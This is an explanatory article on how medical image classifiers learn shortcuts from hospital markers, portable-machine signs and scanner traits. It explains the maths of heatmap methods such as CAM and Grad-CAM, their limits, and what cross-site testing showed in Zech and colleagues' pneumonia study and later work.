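# Heatmaps and the discovery of hospital, scanner and marker artifacts in medical image classifiers

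## How a classifier can read the hospital instead of the disease, and the two ways to catch it

A medical image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a score for each possible diagnosis. Developers train it on thousands of images labeled with a diagnosis, adjusting the network's internal weights until its scores fit the labels. A chest X-ray may include a laterality marker, such as a metal or digital L near an upper corner that shows which side is left. The marker's style often differs between hospitals. If most of the pneumonia cases in the training data come from a hospital that uses a thick, slanted L, the network can learn to raise its pneumonia score whenever that L appears. It will then be right fairly often without using the lungs at all. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning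 models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found that laterality markers were among the strongest cues in a network they had trained to tell hospitals apart.

The letter is an artifact, meaning anything visible in a medical image that comes from how staff took, marked or stored it and not from the patient's body. In this training set it is also a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. An artifact is not always a shortcut, since a letter style that is equally common among ill and healthy patients does not predict the label. Some shortcuts also have no visible form. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* that networks can tell a patient's sex or race from a brain scan, while clinicians generally cannot identify the features that reveal it. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning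 via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists spurious correlations, confounders and Clever Hans behaviour as other names for the phenomenon, the last after a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to its questioner's posture.

Researchers have two main ways to detect this. They can compute a heatmap (or saliency map), an overlay on the image that estimates how much each region influenced the score, and check whether it highlights the corner. Or they can test the network on images from a hospital that supplied no training images and see whether its performance drops.

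### How the shortcut gets in, and why the usual test misses it

Suppose hospital A supplies 100 X-rays, 40 of them with pneumonia, and hospital B supplies 100, 10 of them with pneumonia. A rule that predicts pneumonia whenever the X-ray carries hospital A's letter finds 40 of the 50 ill patients and clears 90 of the 150 healthy ones, without using any information from the lungs. Training adjusts the weights to lower the error on the labels, so the network tends to learn a feature this useful. It can also combine the two sources, with the letter setting a starting score and the lung moving it up or down. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, a blog post from a member of Zech's team, describes this mixture in a network for enlarged hearts, whose heatmaps were bright over both the heart and the markings of the X-ray machine.

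Developers usually check a new classifier with an internal test, in which they set aside a random part of the images before training and measure performance on it afterwards. This can reveal overfitting, where a network has in effect memorised its training images and fails on new ones. It can't reveal that a classifier relies on the letter, because a random split puts the same two letters into the test images in the same proportions, and the rule works as well there as in training.

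*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this problem with a toy example. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which every star was at the top right or bottom left and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network correctly classified new images with the same arrangement, but when the shapes were moved to other positions it did no better than guessing, because it had learned position. At least three rules fit the original images (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller), and testing on more images of the same kind cannot show which one the network uses.

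Geirhos and his co-authors define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under changed conditions. The definition used here does not require that failure. The difference matters for portable radiographs, which staff in every hospital take at the bedside, usually because the patient is too ill to be moved. A network that relies on signs of a portable machine may therefore keep much of its performance at a new hospital while still using something other than the disease.

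### How a heatmap comes about

The simplest method is the plain gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the case where the score S is just a weighted sum of the pixels of the image I, that is S(I) = w·I + b. There the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance. A real network is far from a weighted sum, but in the close neighbourhood of one particular image I₀ a weighted sum approximates it (this is the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights are the derivatives of the score:

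w = ∂S/∂I, taken at I₀

M(i, j) = |w(i, j)|

M is the heatmap, and a single backward pass through the network yields all of it. A pixel is bright if a small change there would move the score a lot. That is not quite what one wants to know about a marker, namely what would happen if the letter were absent or different, and the absolute value hides whether the pixel pushes the score up or down. Maps of this kind also tend to look like white noise, as Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, complain. (Expected gradients, a descendant that researchers used on COVID-19 detectors, averages the gradient over many blends of the image with reference images.)

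The other common family of heatmaps comes from deeper inside the network. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, then more filters over the resulting output, layer after layer. The last of these layers produces a stack of feature maps, small grids of numbers each showing how strongly one learned pattern is present at each place. Many networks then average each feature map down to one number (global average pooling) and use a weighted sum of the averages as the score.

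Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, observed that one can do these two sums in the other order. Let fₖ(p) be the value of feature map k in cell p, wₖ the weight of that map for the diagnosis, and Z the number of cells. Then, leaving out a constant,

S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σₚ fₖ(p) = (1/Z) Σₚ M(p), where M(p) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(p)

The grid M is the class activation map. Each cell holds that place's contribution, and the average of the cells is the score.

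Suppose a classifier has two feature maps, each a 2 by 2 grid. One responds to a metal letter and has a weight of 2 for pneumonia, and the other responds to haze in the lung and has a weight of 1.

| Cell | Letter map | Haze map | Class activation map (2 × letter + 1 × haze) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Top right | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
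| Average | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The network computes its score from the two averages, 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, which is also the average of the cells in the last column. The top right of the image, where the letter is, accounts for 8 of that column's 12 points, so colouring the image by the column highlights that corner.

This only works for networks with the simple ending. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction by using gradients in place of the weights. For each feature map they average the derivative of the score over all cells, and then they combine the maps:

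αₖ = (1/Z) Σₚ ∂S/∂fₖ(p)

L(p) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ fₖ(p))

For a network with the simple ending, this gives back the class activation map. In the example, the derivative is 2/4 in every cell of the letter map and 1/4 in every cell of the haze map, so the four values of L are 0.25, 2, 0.5 and 0.25. These are the values in the last column of the table divided by four, and the division makes no visible difference once the software stretches the colours to full range. The formula also discards anything below zero, keeping only evidence in favour of the diagnosis, and this can hide a shortcut. In one of the blog post's images, the letter of a non-portable machine counted against an enlarged heart. The post's heatmap keeps negative values and shows them in blue, but Grad-CAM would have left that corner dark.

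### What a bright corner entitles one to say

For a network with the simple ending, a bright cell in a class activation map shows exactly how much the features computed at that place added to the class score for that image. People often read more than that into heatmaps.

A bright cell in the heatmap doesn't identify which property of the image the classifier used. A bright corner may contain a letter, but it also contains the edge of the exposed area, some background grey and perhaps a shoulder, so someone has to guess which of these affected the score. Brightness also doesn't show that the diagnosis depends on the corner. In the example, the score without the letter would be 1, which might still be high enough for a diagnosis of pneumonia. A heatmap of one patient's image is also weak evidence of what the classifier uses in the next patient's.

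A heatmap that highlights the lungs is also weaker evidence than it seems that the network is reading the disease. If the network relies on the grain of a particular scanner, that grain is in the lungs as much as anywhere, so the heatmap will look medically sensible. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, warns that visually plausible maps need not reflect how the model reached its decision and may mislead clinicians. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) notes that for networks with the simple ending, the class activation map is an exact rearrangement of the class score. As the table shows, the two contain the same numbers, so even an accurate map is not independent evidence that the score is right.

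Even the exact statement fails for Grad-CAM on networks with more complicated final layers. Draelos and Carin traced this to Grad-CAM's averaging of derivatives. Suppose a 2×2 feature map has the value 4 in the top right and bottom left cells. The network's final layer gives the bottom left a weight of 2 and the other three cells a weight of 0, so the top right contributes nothing to the score. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole map by the average derivative, (0 + 0 + 2 + 0)/4 = 0.5, so both cells get a value of 2 and look equally important. Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own derivative, giving 0 for the top right and 8 for the bottom left.

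Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, showed that this happens in a realistic network. They fixed some of its weights at zero so that the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the output, then trained it on everyday photographs. The right answer was still among its top five 87% of the time. They then gave it images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blocked part. Grad-CAM put about 22% of the heatmap's total strength (by its Euclidean norm) in the blocked part. HiResCAM put none there, but it also left blank a good deal of the image that the network did use. DenseNet-121, a standard choice for chest X-rays, has the simple ending and avoids this problem. Readers of a published heatmap should still check which network and method produced it.

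Heatmaps are also coarse. Researchers commonly shrink an X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels for the network, and the last feature maps of DenseNet-121 are then 7 by 7. The heatmap therefore has 49 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. On a film 35 centimetres wide, each cell is 5 centimetres across, large enough to hold a letter, a line of printed text and the border of the image. The smooth colours in published figures come from enlarging this grid and add no detail. Each cell also draws on an area of the image wider than its own square, because every filter takes in neighbouring values, so a bright patch can extend well beyond the feature that caused it. Zhou and his colleagues thought a 7 by 7 grid too coarse for accurate localisation. Their modified network with a 14 by 14 grid misplaced objects in 43% of photographs, against 49% for the original, even though it was slightly worse at naming them.

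### Sensitivity, specificity, AUC and the external test

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the network flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. Suppose a network gives two ill patients scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy patients scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. If the hospital treats any score above 0.5 as positive, the network flags one of the two ill patients, for a sensitivity of 0.5, and clears two of the three healthy ones, for a specificity of 0.67. Both measures can change with the threshold. Lowering it to 0.35 would raise the sensitivity to 1 and leave the specificity unchanged.

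The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The five patients form six pairs of one ill and one healthy person, and the ill person has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

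Since the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it can stay the same while a classifier becomes useless at its old threshold. If we halve all five scores, the AUC is still 0.83, but the sensitivity is zero because nobody scores above 0.5 any more. Chapagai and colleagues saw something similar when they tested a network on images from Stanford instead of the hospital where they had trained it. Its sensitivity for edema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 0.424 to 0.008, while its AUC for edema was still above 0.82.

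In the example of the two hospitals, there are 50 × 150 = 7,500 pairs of an ill and a healthy patient. The rule that uses only the letter ranks 3,600 of them correctly, because the ill patient has A's letter and the healthy one has B's. In another 3,300, both patients have the same letter, and each tie counts as half a correct ranking. The AUC is therefore (3,600 + 1,650)/7,500 = 0.70, and an internal test on new images in the same proportions would also give 0.70. An external test, or cross-site validation, uses images from a hospital or collection that supplied no training images. At hospital C, everyone has the same letter, whatever its style, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5. The difference of 0.20 between the internal and external results is the generalization gap.

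(Scoring hospitals A and B separately would also have exposed this rule, since within each of them it ties everyone. That takes a record of which image came from where, and it does nothing about markers that differ between wards of one hospital unless somebody thinks to split by ward.)

A real gap is harder to interpret than this one. Hospital C may have milder cases, or its radiologists may use the word pneumonia more freely, and either can raise or lower the AUC. So a gap is a reason to look for a shortcut, but it doesn't identify the cause.

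### Four jobs for the evidence

The statement "the network was using the marker" combines several claims that need different kinds of evidence. Something must first raise the suspicion that the network has learned the wrong thing. Someone must then identify the artifact, prove that the model uses it and not just that it appears in the image, and measure how much worse patients fare because of it.

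The original Grad-CAM paper gives an example from outside medicine in which a test suggested a problem and heatmaps helped identify the cause. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 pictures of each from a search engine. It did well on further pictures from the search engine but less well, at 82%, on a separate test set. The heatmaps lay over faces and hair, from which the researchers inferred that the network was using gender. The training pictures fitted this explanation, since 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of pictures the same, and trained again. The new network reached 90% on a more balanced test set. The eight-point difference is a rough measure of the harm. It is also decent evidence that the first network used gender, though indirect, because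 retraining changes everything in a network at once.

To show directly that a classifier uses a feature, researchers have to change the image. In an edit test, they change one feature, for instance by swapping one hospital's marker for another's, and measure how the score changes. In the 2 by 2 example, erasing the letter sets the letter map to zero and lowers the score from 3 to 1. In real images, covering the letter with a grey square may affect the score in its own right, because the training images may not have included such squares. Swapping two real markers reduces this problem, and covering a patch of the same size elsewhere gives a comparison. To make a counterfactual image, a generative model alters the picture until the classifier's answer changes, and researchers then look at what was altered. This can also help them name the artifact, if a person can recognise the alteration.

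An edit test may show that the marker moves the score by 0.02, which proves that the network uses it, but a shift that small might never change a diagnosis. To measure the harm, researchers have to count the patients the network misclassifies when the artifact and the disease no longer go together. This requires images from another hospital, or at least a set from their own in which ill and healthy patients carry the same marks.

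## Pneumonia models and the metal token that named the hospital

The best-known case of a network that used hospital markers comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which tested whether a network that detects pneumonia in one hospital's X-rays also does so in another's. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had checked this for an X-ray classifier before. The paper, published in PLOS Medicine in November 2018, is the finished version of the preprint on confounding variables that Zech and colleagues had posted in July.

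The researchers used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's network of hospitals. The share labelled as pneumonia was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% at Indiana. The researchers suggested two reasons for Mount Sinai's high figure. Most of its X-rays were portable ones of inpatients, whereas all of Indiana's came from outpatients. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays from their written reports also counted pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two collections used.

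### What the networks scored

The team copied the design of CheXNet, a 2017 pneumonia detector that uses a DenseNet-121 pretrained on everyday photographs. They trained one version on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and held out a fifth of the patients at each hospital for testing. They didn't train any pneumonia network on Indiana images. The AUCs were as follows.

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana test |
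| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

This allows five comparisons between a network's internal result and its result at a hospital that supplied no training images. The internal result was significantly better in three. The NIH network scored 0.750 internally and 0.695 at Mount Sinai, the Mount Sinai network scored 0.802 internally and 0.717 at NIH, and the pooled network scored 0.931 on the mixture and 0.815 at Indiana. The two single-hospital networks also did a little worse at Indiana than internally, but not significantly.

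That is weak reassurance, because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. If one of them dropped from the top of a network's ranking to the bottom, the AUC would fall by about 0.026. The 95% confidence interval for the pooled network at Indiana runs from 0.745 to 0.885, and the intervals for the other two are wider. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed real drops there.

The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 is the largest of the three, but the unusual figure is the 0.931, which the pooled network reached only when the team tested it on NIH and Mount Sinai patients together. Within NIH it scored 0.733 and within Mount Sinai 0.805, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital. The fall doesn't mean the pooled network broke down at a new hospital. It ranked Indiana's patients better than either of the other networks did, and its AUC there was higher than on NIH's patients,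 whose hospital had supplied much of its training data.

Specificity follows the same pattern. With the threshold set to detect 95% of the pneumonia cases in each test set, the pooled network correctly classified 71% of the healthy X-rays as negative in the combined test set, but only 45% at Mount Sinai, 24% at NIH and 23% at Indiana. Any of the three sites would have had far more false alarms than it expected if it had bought the network for screening based on the 71% figure.

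### A ranking that uses only the hospital's name

The mixture can raise the AUC because many of its pairs of an ill and a healthy patient have one member from each hospital. To see how much this is worth, take a ranking that ignores the image and puts every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. The test set had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. If pneumonia was as common in them as in the full collections, the numbers are roughly these:

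| Hospital | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mount Sinai | 2,869 | 5,519 |
| NIH | 265 | 21,797 |

There are 3,134 ill and 27,316 healthy cases, which makes 85.6 million pairs. The ranking is right when the ill case comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, in 2,869 × 21,797 = 62.5 million pairs. When both come from the same hospital they tie. This happens in 15.8 million pairs at Mount Sinai and 5.8 million at NIH, and each tie counts as half. The ranking is wrong in the remaining 1.5 million pairs, so

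AUC = (62.5 + 21.6/2) / 85.6 ≈ 0.857

Zech and colleagues ran this ranking on their test images after outside reviewers had read the analysis, and got 0.861. The small difference is probably because the test images did not exactly match the whole collection. The sensitivity, specificity and accuracy reported for Mount Sinai imply that about 35.7% of its test images had pneumonia, and with that share the calculation gives 0.860. Ranking by hospital alone thus scores higher on the mixture than any of the networks did within a single hospital.

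The same arithmetic accounts for the 0.931. Suppose a ranking again puts every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray, but breaks the ties within each hospital as well as the pooled network did, with an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It would order 62.5 + 0.805 × 15.8 + 0.733 × 5.8 = 79.5 million pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.929. With the corrected share of 35.7%, the AUC is 0.931.

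This agreement does not prove that the pooled network worked that way. Mount Sinai's patients were older and sicker, and 46% of their X-rays showed fluid around the lungs, against 12% at NIH. A network that used only the lungs might therefore also rank many of them above NIH's patients. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images could not have learned that NIH images rarely carry a pneumonia label, yet it still reached 0.862 on the mixture.

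### Setting the pneumonia rates by hand

To test whether a network would use the hospital to predict pneumonia, Zech and colleagues varied how strongly the two were associated. They drew five cohorts of 20,000 patients, each with 10,000 from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, with equal rates in men and women. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied. They trained a new network on each cohort, then tested it on held-out patients with the same split and on Indiana's X-rays. The third column of the table, which is not from the paper, gives the AUC for predicting pneumonia from the hospital's name alone, given each hospital's pneumonia rate.

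| Cohort | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital's name alone | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mount Sinai severe | 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| Mount Sinai mild | 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| Balanced | 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| NIH mild | 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| NIH severe | 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network did almost as well on the Indiana X-rays as on its internal test data. The internal X-rays still came from two hospitals with different markers, but the markers no longer predicted pneumonia. As the rates diverged, the internal AUC rose but the Indiana AUC did not.

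This experiment is the study's causal evidence. The researchers set the pneumonia rates in the five cohorts themselves, and the internal scores changed with those rates. NIH and Mount Sinai also differ in their patients' ages, how ill the patients are, their machines and their labels. In the original data, any of these differences might explain why the pooled network did so well on the mixture. But they are present in all five cohorts, so they can't easily explain the changes from one cohort to the next.

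The internal AUC also rose, from 0.739 to 0.849, in the cohort where nearly all the ill patients came from NIH. This is hard to explain unless the network learned from its training data which hospital's X-rays were more likely to show pneumonia. If Mount Sinai patients' lungs look worse in general, a network that reads only lungs would have a higher AUC when nearly all the ill patients come from Mount Sinai, but it should have a lower one when they come from NIH. Such a difference in the lungs may still partly explain why the Mount Sinai cohorts have the highest internal scores.

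The experiment gives strong evidence that unequal pneumonia rates inflate the internal result, but only suggestive evidence that they make a network worse at finding pneumonia elsewhere. The networks trained on the four unequal cohorts all scored lower at Indiana than the one trained on the balanced cohort. The lowest score was 0.641, against 0.732 for the balanced cohort, but with 39 cases the confidence intervals of those two results overlap (0.552 to 0.730 and 0.645 to 0.819). The paper's significance tests compare each network's Indiana score only with its own internal score, so they don't show whether the networks differ from one another at Indiana. The experiment also doesn't identify which feature the networks used to recognise the hospital.

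### What the heatmaps showed, and of which network

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network solely to identify which hospital system an image came from. It was right on 22,050 of 22,062 test images from NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. The paper includes heatmaps for this network but not for the pneumonia network.

The maps are a variant of the class activation map, with 7 by 7 cells. For each cell p and each hospital system h, the team computed

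Yₕ(p) = Σₖ wₖₕ fₖ(p) + bₕ

This is the earlier formula, with separate weights wₖₕ for each hospital system and a constant bₕ. The team then applied the softmax function, which turns the cell's three numbers into probabilities that add up to 1, as if the cell were the whole image:

P(NIH | p) = exp(Y_NIH(p)) / [exp(Y_NIH(p)) + exp(Y_Sinai(p)) + exp(Y_Indiana(p))]

In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells each identified NIH with a probability of at least 95%. The count per image ranged from 21 to 49. On the averaged map, the evidence of the hospital was especially strong in the corners, but it appeared nearly everywhere.

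A map of these probabilities therefore does little to single out the marker. Suppose that 48 cells have a Y of 4 for NIH and 0 for the other two, and that the cell with the metal token has 12, 0 and 0. The softmax gives NIH a probability of 0.965 in the ordinary cells and 0.99999 in the token's cell, and the two would look the same on a colour scale from 0 to 1. To bring out the marker in individual images, the team instead calculated Y_NIH − Y_Sinai − Y_Indiana in each cell and subtracted the mean over all 49 cells. In the example the mean is 4.16, so the token's cell gets 7.84 and every other cell gets −0.16. The token's cell now appears bright and the others dark, although each dark cell on its own still gives NIH a probability of 0.965.

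Zech and colleagues explain in their caption that the pictures of individual X-rays highlight only the most influential regions, and they write in the discussion that the networks "did not require this indicator". They suspected that the networks picked up subtler differences in how each hospital takes, processes and compresses its images. But a reader who sees only the picture with the bright token will probably conclude that the network depended on it.

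Heatmaps generally have difficulty showing cues that are spread over the whole image. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes this problem with projection, which is whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back (AP) or from back to front (PA). A network could tell the two apart almost perfectly, but expected-gradients maps showed no particular region that revealed the projection. The researchers then trained a second network to predict the projection from the pneumonia classifier's score alone. It did this far better than it predicted the patient's sex, where it did no better than chance. This method tests the pneumonia classifier itself, which the maps of Zech and colleagues do not. However, the result does not prove that the classifier uses a shortcut, because if pneumonia is more common in one projection,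 even a perfect detector's score will predict the projection to some extent.

### Did heatmaps discover the token?

Retellings tend to treat the two networks as one. The near-perfect accuracy belongs to the network that the team trained to identify hospitals, but Geirhos and colleagues attribute it to the pneumonia classifier. They write that this classifier learned to identify hospitals, for example from a metal token, and predicted reasonably well "without learning much about pneumonia at all". But the pooled pneumonia network had learned something about pneumonia, or about signs that go with it, since it scored 0.733 and 0.805 within single hospitals, where identifying the hospital doesn't help. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) makes the more cautious claim that hospital tokens could serve as cues.

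Papers also tend to credit heatmaps with findings of this sort. *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models* says heatmaps exposed hospital-specific markings as a shortcut in COVID-19 classifiers, and *Predicting COVID-19 Pneumonia Severity on Chest X-ray with Deep Learning* (2020) cites Zech and colleagues as one of its reasons for using heatmaps.

The heatmaps in the pneumonia study seem to have come after the tests across hospitals. In both the preprint and the journal paper, Zech and colleagues write that they planned the hospital-naming analysis, which included the heatmaps, after they had trained the pneumonia networks and tested them across sites. News coverage at the time fits this order. Imaging Technology News (2018) presented the study as one about worse performance at outside hospitals and mentioned neither heatmaps nor the token. Still, someone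 on the team may well have noticed the letters earlier, since the study had no analysis plan written in advance and a methods section doesn't record everything as it happened.

The heatmaps helped identify one of the cues. They highlighted a corner of the image, where a person could recognise the metal token and check that its style differed between hospitals. But the team did not cover the token or swap it for another hospital's, so they did not directly measure how much it mattered, even to the network that identified hospitals. It is a further but reasonable inference that the pneumonia network used the token, since such networks used the hospital as a cue and the token was among the clearest signs of it. Zech's later blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, shows heatmaps of disease networks with bright markers, but those networks were trained only on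 NIH images, so the markers could only distinguish machines or wards within NIH.

### Naming the hospital with the markers gone

The count of 35.7 cells suggests, but does not prove, that a network could do without the token. A cell over the lung may still contain some trace of a letter in the corner, because each cell depends partly on pixels outside its own square. Removing the markers and retraining the network would be a cleaner test.

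Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, tested whether a network could tell which of four public collections an X-ray came from. Three were American (the NIH images, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR) and one, PadChest, was Spanish. They took 100,000 frontal X-rays from each, saved them all in the same file format and size, cropped them to a box around the lungs, and put black patches over the two top corners, where markers most often appear. A ResNet50 network still identified the collection with an F1 score of 99.28%, where guessing would give 25%. F1 combines how many of a collection's images the network finds with how often it is right when it assigns an image to that collection. Larger patches made almost no difference. When they blacked out everything except the lungs, the heart and the large vessels near them, the score was 98.96%.

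They also tested which cues to the source remained. Organ outlines alone, drawn as white lines on black, gave a score of about 89%, which may reflect differences in the patients or in how staff frame the picture. Cutting the cropped image into patches and shuffling them barely lowered the score, to 97.8%. Shuffling all the individual pixels, which destroys shape and texture and leaves only the mix of grey values, lowered it to 62.5%. The grey values alone therefore carry a good deal of information about the source, and fine texture probably supplies most of the rest.

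Dack and Dai's Grad-CAM heatmaps of these networks lay mainly over the lungs, although the networks were only naming the collection.

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, had already shown how little of the image a network needs. They trained networks on crops from the centre of X-rays from the same four collections. With a crop of 128 by 128 pixels the network named the right collection 99.4% of the time, with 32 by 32 pixels 90.4%, and with 8 by 8 pixels 73%. No corner marker can be in a crop that small. An easier task, telling MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert from NIH and PadChest, was possible with 99.6% accuracy from the 8 by 8 crop. That division happens to match the file formats, since Dack and Dai had to convert the NIH and PadChest images from PNG to JPG. Traces of compression may therefore be part of the answer, as Zech and colleagues had suspected. (*Limitations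 of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also reports near-perfect naming of these four collections, but with the text markers left in, so it can't separate the markers from the rest.)

Compton and colleagues also examined networks trained, like the pneumonia network, to detect disease. They fitted a linear classifier to the numbers each network computes just before its final layer. The classifier could tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly, even hospitals that had supplied no training images, but the same numbers gave only 70 to 80% accuracy on the disease. This doesn't show that the networks used the hospital information to detect disease. Compton and colleagues mention earlier work in which even an untrained network's features grouped X-rays by scanner.

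Their evidence that networks use hospital-specific signals comes from a larger experiment similar to the one with engineered cohorts. They trained networks on one hospital's images, then on images from that hospital and a second one, for every ordered pair of the four collections and each of nine labels, giving 108 settings. They tested each network on both hospitals and recorded its accuracy in four groups: ill and healthy patients at each hospital. In 47 settings (43%), adding the second hospital's images lowered accuracy in the worst-performing group, even though the external test used that same hospital.

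If a network has learned to associate hospital A with disease, its accuracy should rise for A's ill patients and B's healthy ones, and fall for A's healthy patients and B's ill ones. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 settings. Pneumonia detection was among the tasks that worsened most, while detection of enlarged hearts nearly always improved. They suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so a network benefits less from identifying the hospital.

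The balanced cohort of 2018 suggests a remedy, which is to make the disease equally common in both hospitals' training images. Compton and colleagues tried this by discarding healthy patients from the hospital with less disease. Balancing improved the result in 45 of the 47 settings where adding a second hospital had done harm, but the network then beat one trained on a single hospital in only 33 of these. In the other 61 settings, where the second hospital had helped, balancing worsened the result 26 times, probably because it discards images.

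## Portable machines, scanner brands and sicker patients

Pneumonia rates also differ within a single hospital. Patients who get a portable X-ray are sicker, and more of them have pneumonia, fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart. A network can therefore use signs of a portable machine as a shortcut for predicting all three.

The NIH dataset records each image's projection but not whether the machine was portable. Hospitals use AP mainly for patients who can't stand. Yayan (2026), in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, compared 44,805 AP images from the dataset with 67,299 PA images, adjusting for age and sex. AP images had 3.27 times the odds of being labeled with consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus). The odds ratio was 1.90 for infiltration, a vaguer term for haze in the lung, 1.66 for fluid around the lungs and 1.19 for an enlarged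 heart. Sicker patients probably account for only part of this. AP projection magnifies the heart, and fluid spreads out behind the lungs when a patient lies down, so the same body can look different in the two projections. Yayan had no data on how ill the patients were and could not separate the two effects.

It is possible to estimate what this cue is worth by itself. For a classifier that uses only one yes-or-no feature,

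AUC = ½ + ½ × (share of ill patients with the feature − share of healthy patients with it)

About 40% of the NIH images are AP, and 4.2% have the consolidation label. With an odds ratio of 3.27, roughly 67% of the images with consolidation are AP, compared with 39% of the others, so ranking images by projection alone gives an AUC of about 0.64. The same calculation for an enlarged heart gives 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

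### Heatmaps of networks that diagnose disease

In John Zech's 2018 blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, heatmaps of a disease network trained on NIH images did draw attention to cues of this kind. For each of the 49 cells, Zech calculated the probability of disease that the network would give on the basis of that cell alone, and compared it with the share of all patients who had the disease:

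value of a cell = ln(p_subregion / p_baseline)

Pneumonia has a baseline of 1.2% in the NIH images. A cell with a probability of 2.4% gets ln 2 = 0.69, one with 1.2% gets 0, and one with 0.6% gets −0.69. If the network has the simple ending and the probabilities are small, the average of the 49 values is nearly equal to the same logarithm calculated for the whole image.

The heatmap was bright over the enlarged heart, the edges of the image and markings that included the word PORTABLE. Zech attributes this to the network having learned that portable X-rays more often show enlarged hearts. Yayan's ratio of 1.19 suggests that this would not have helped the network much, at least if projection is a fair stand-in for portability. But a particular machine may have served a ward full of heart patients, in which case its marker would predict an enlarged heart better than the projection does.

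The pneumonia examples are more worrying. The network gave one patient a probability of 5%, which is low but at the 97.5th percentile for the collection. The 49 values for that image should average about ln(5/1.2) = 1.4. The signs of pneumonia were mainly in the lower right lung, but two of the most suspicious areas there had negative values, so higher values elsewhere had to offset them. The largest values lay along the lower edges of the image, where the framing may indicate which machine was used or how staff used it. Another patient got 2.4%, at the 88th percentile, despite a large negative value over the abnormality in the upper right lung. In that image, the positive values lay over the word "PORTABLE", the markers, and the bottom and side edges.

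Zech's impression was that the network relied on such features more for pneumonia than for enlarged hearts, probably because pneumonia is harder to see. Another possible reason, based on Yayan's figures, is that the cue predicts pneumonia better. The odds of infiltration or consolidation, the nearest equivalent of pneumonia in that analysis, were 2.14 times as high in AP images.

A few chosen images can show that a network sometimes ranks a patient highly for reasons outside the lungs, but not how often, which the post doesn't count. The post also focuses mostly on patients who had the disease. If the edges of the heatmaps are just as bright for healthy patients, those regions raise everyone's score and don't help the network tell sick patients from healthy ones. Zech also didn't erase the word PORTABLE and run the image again.

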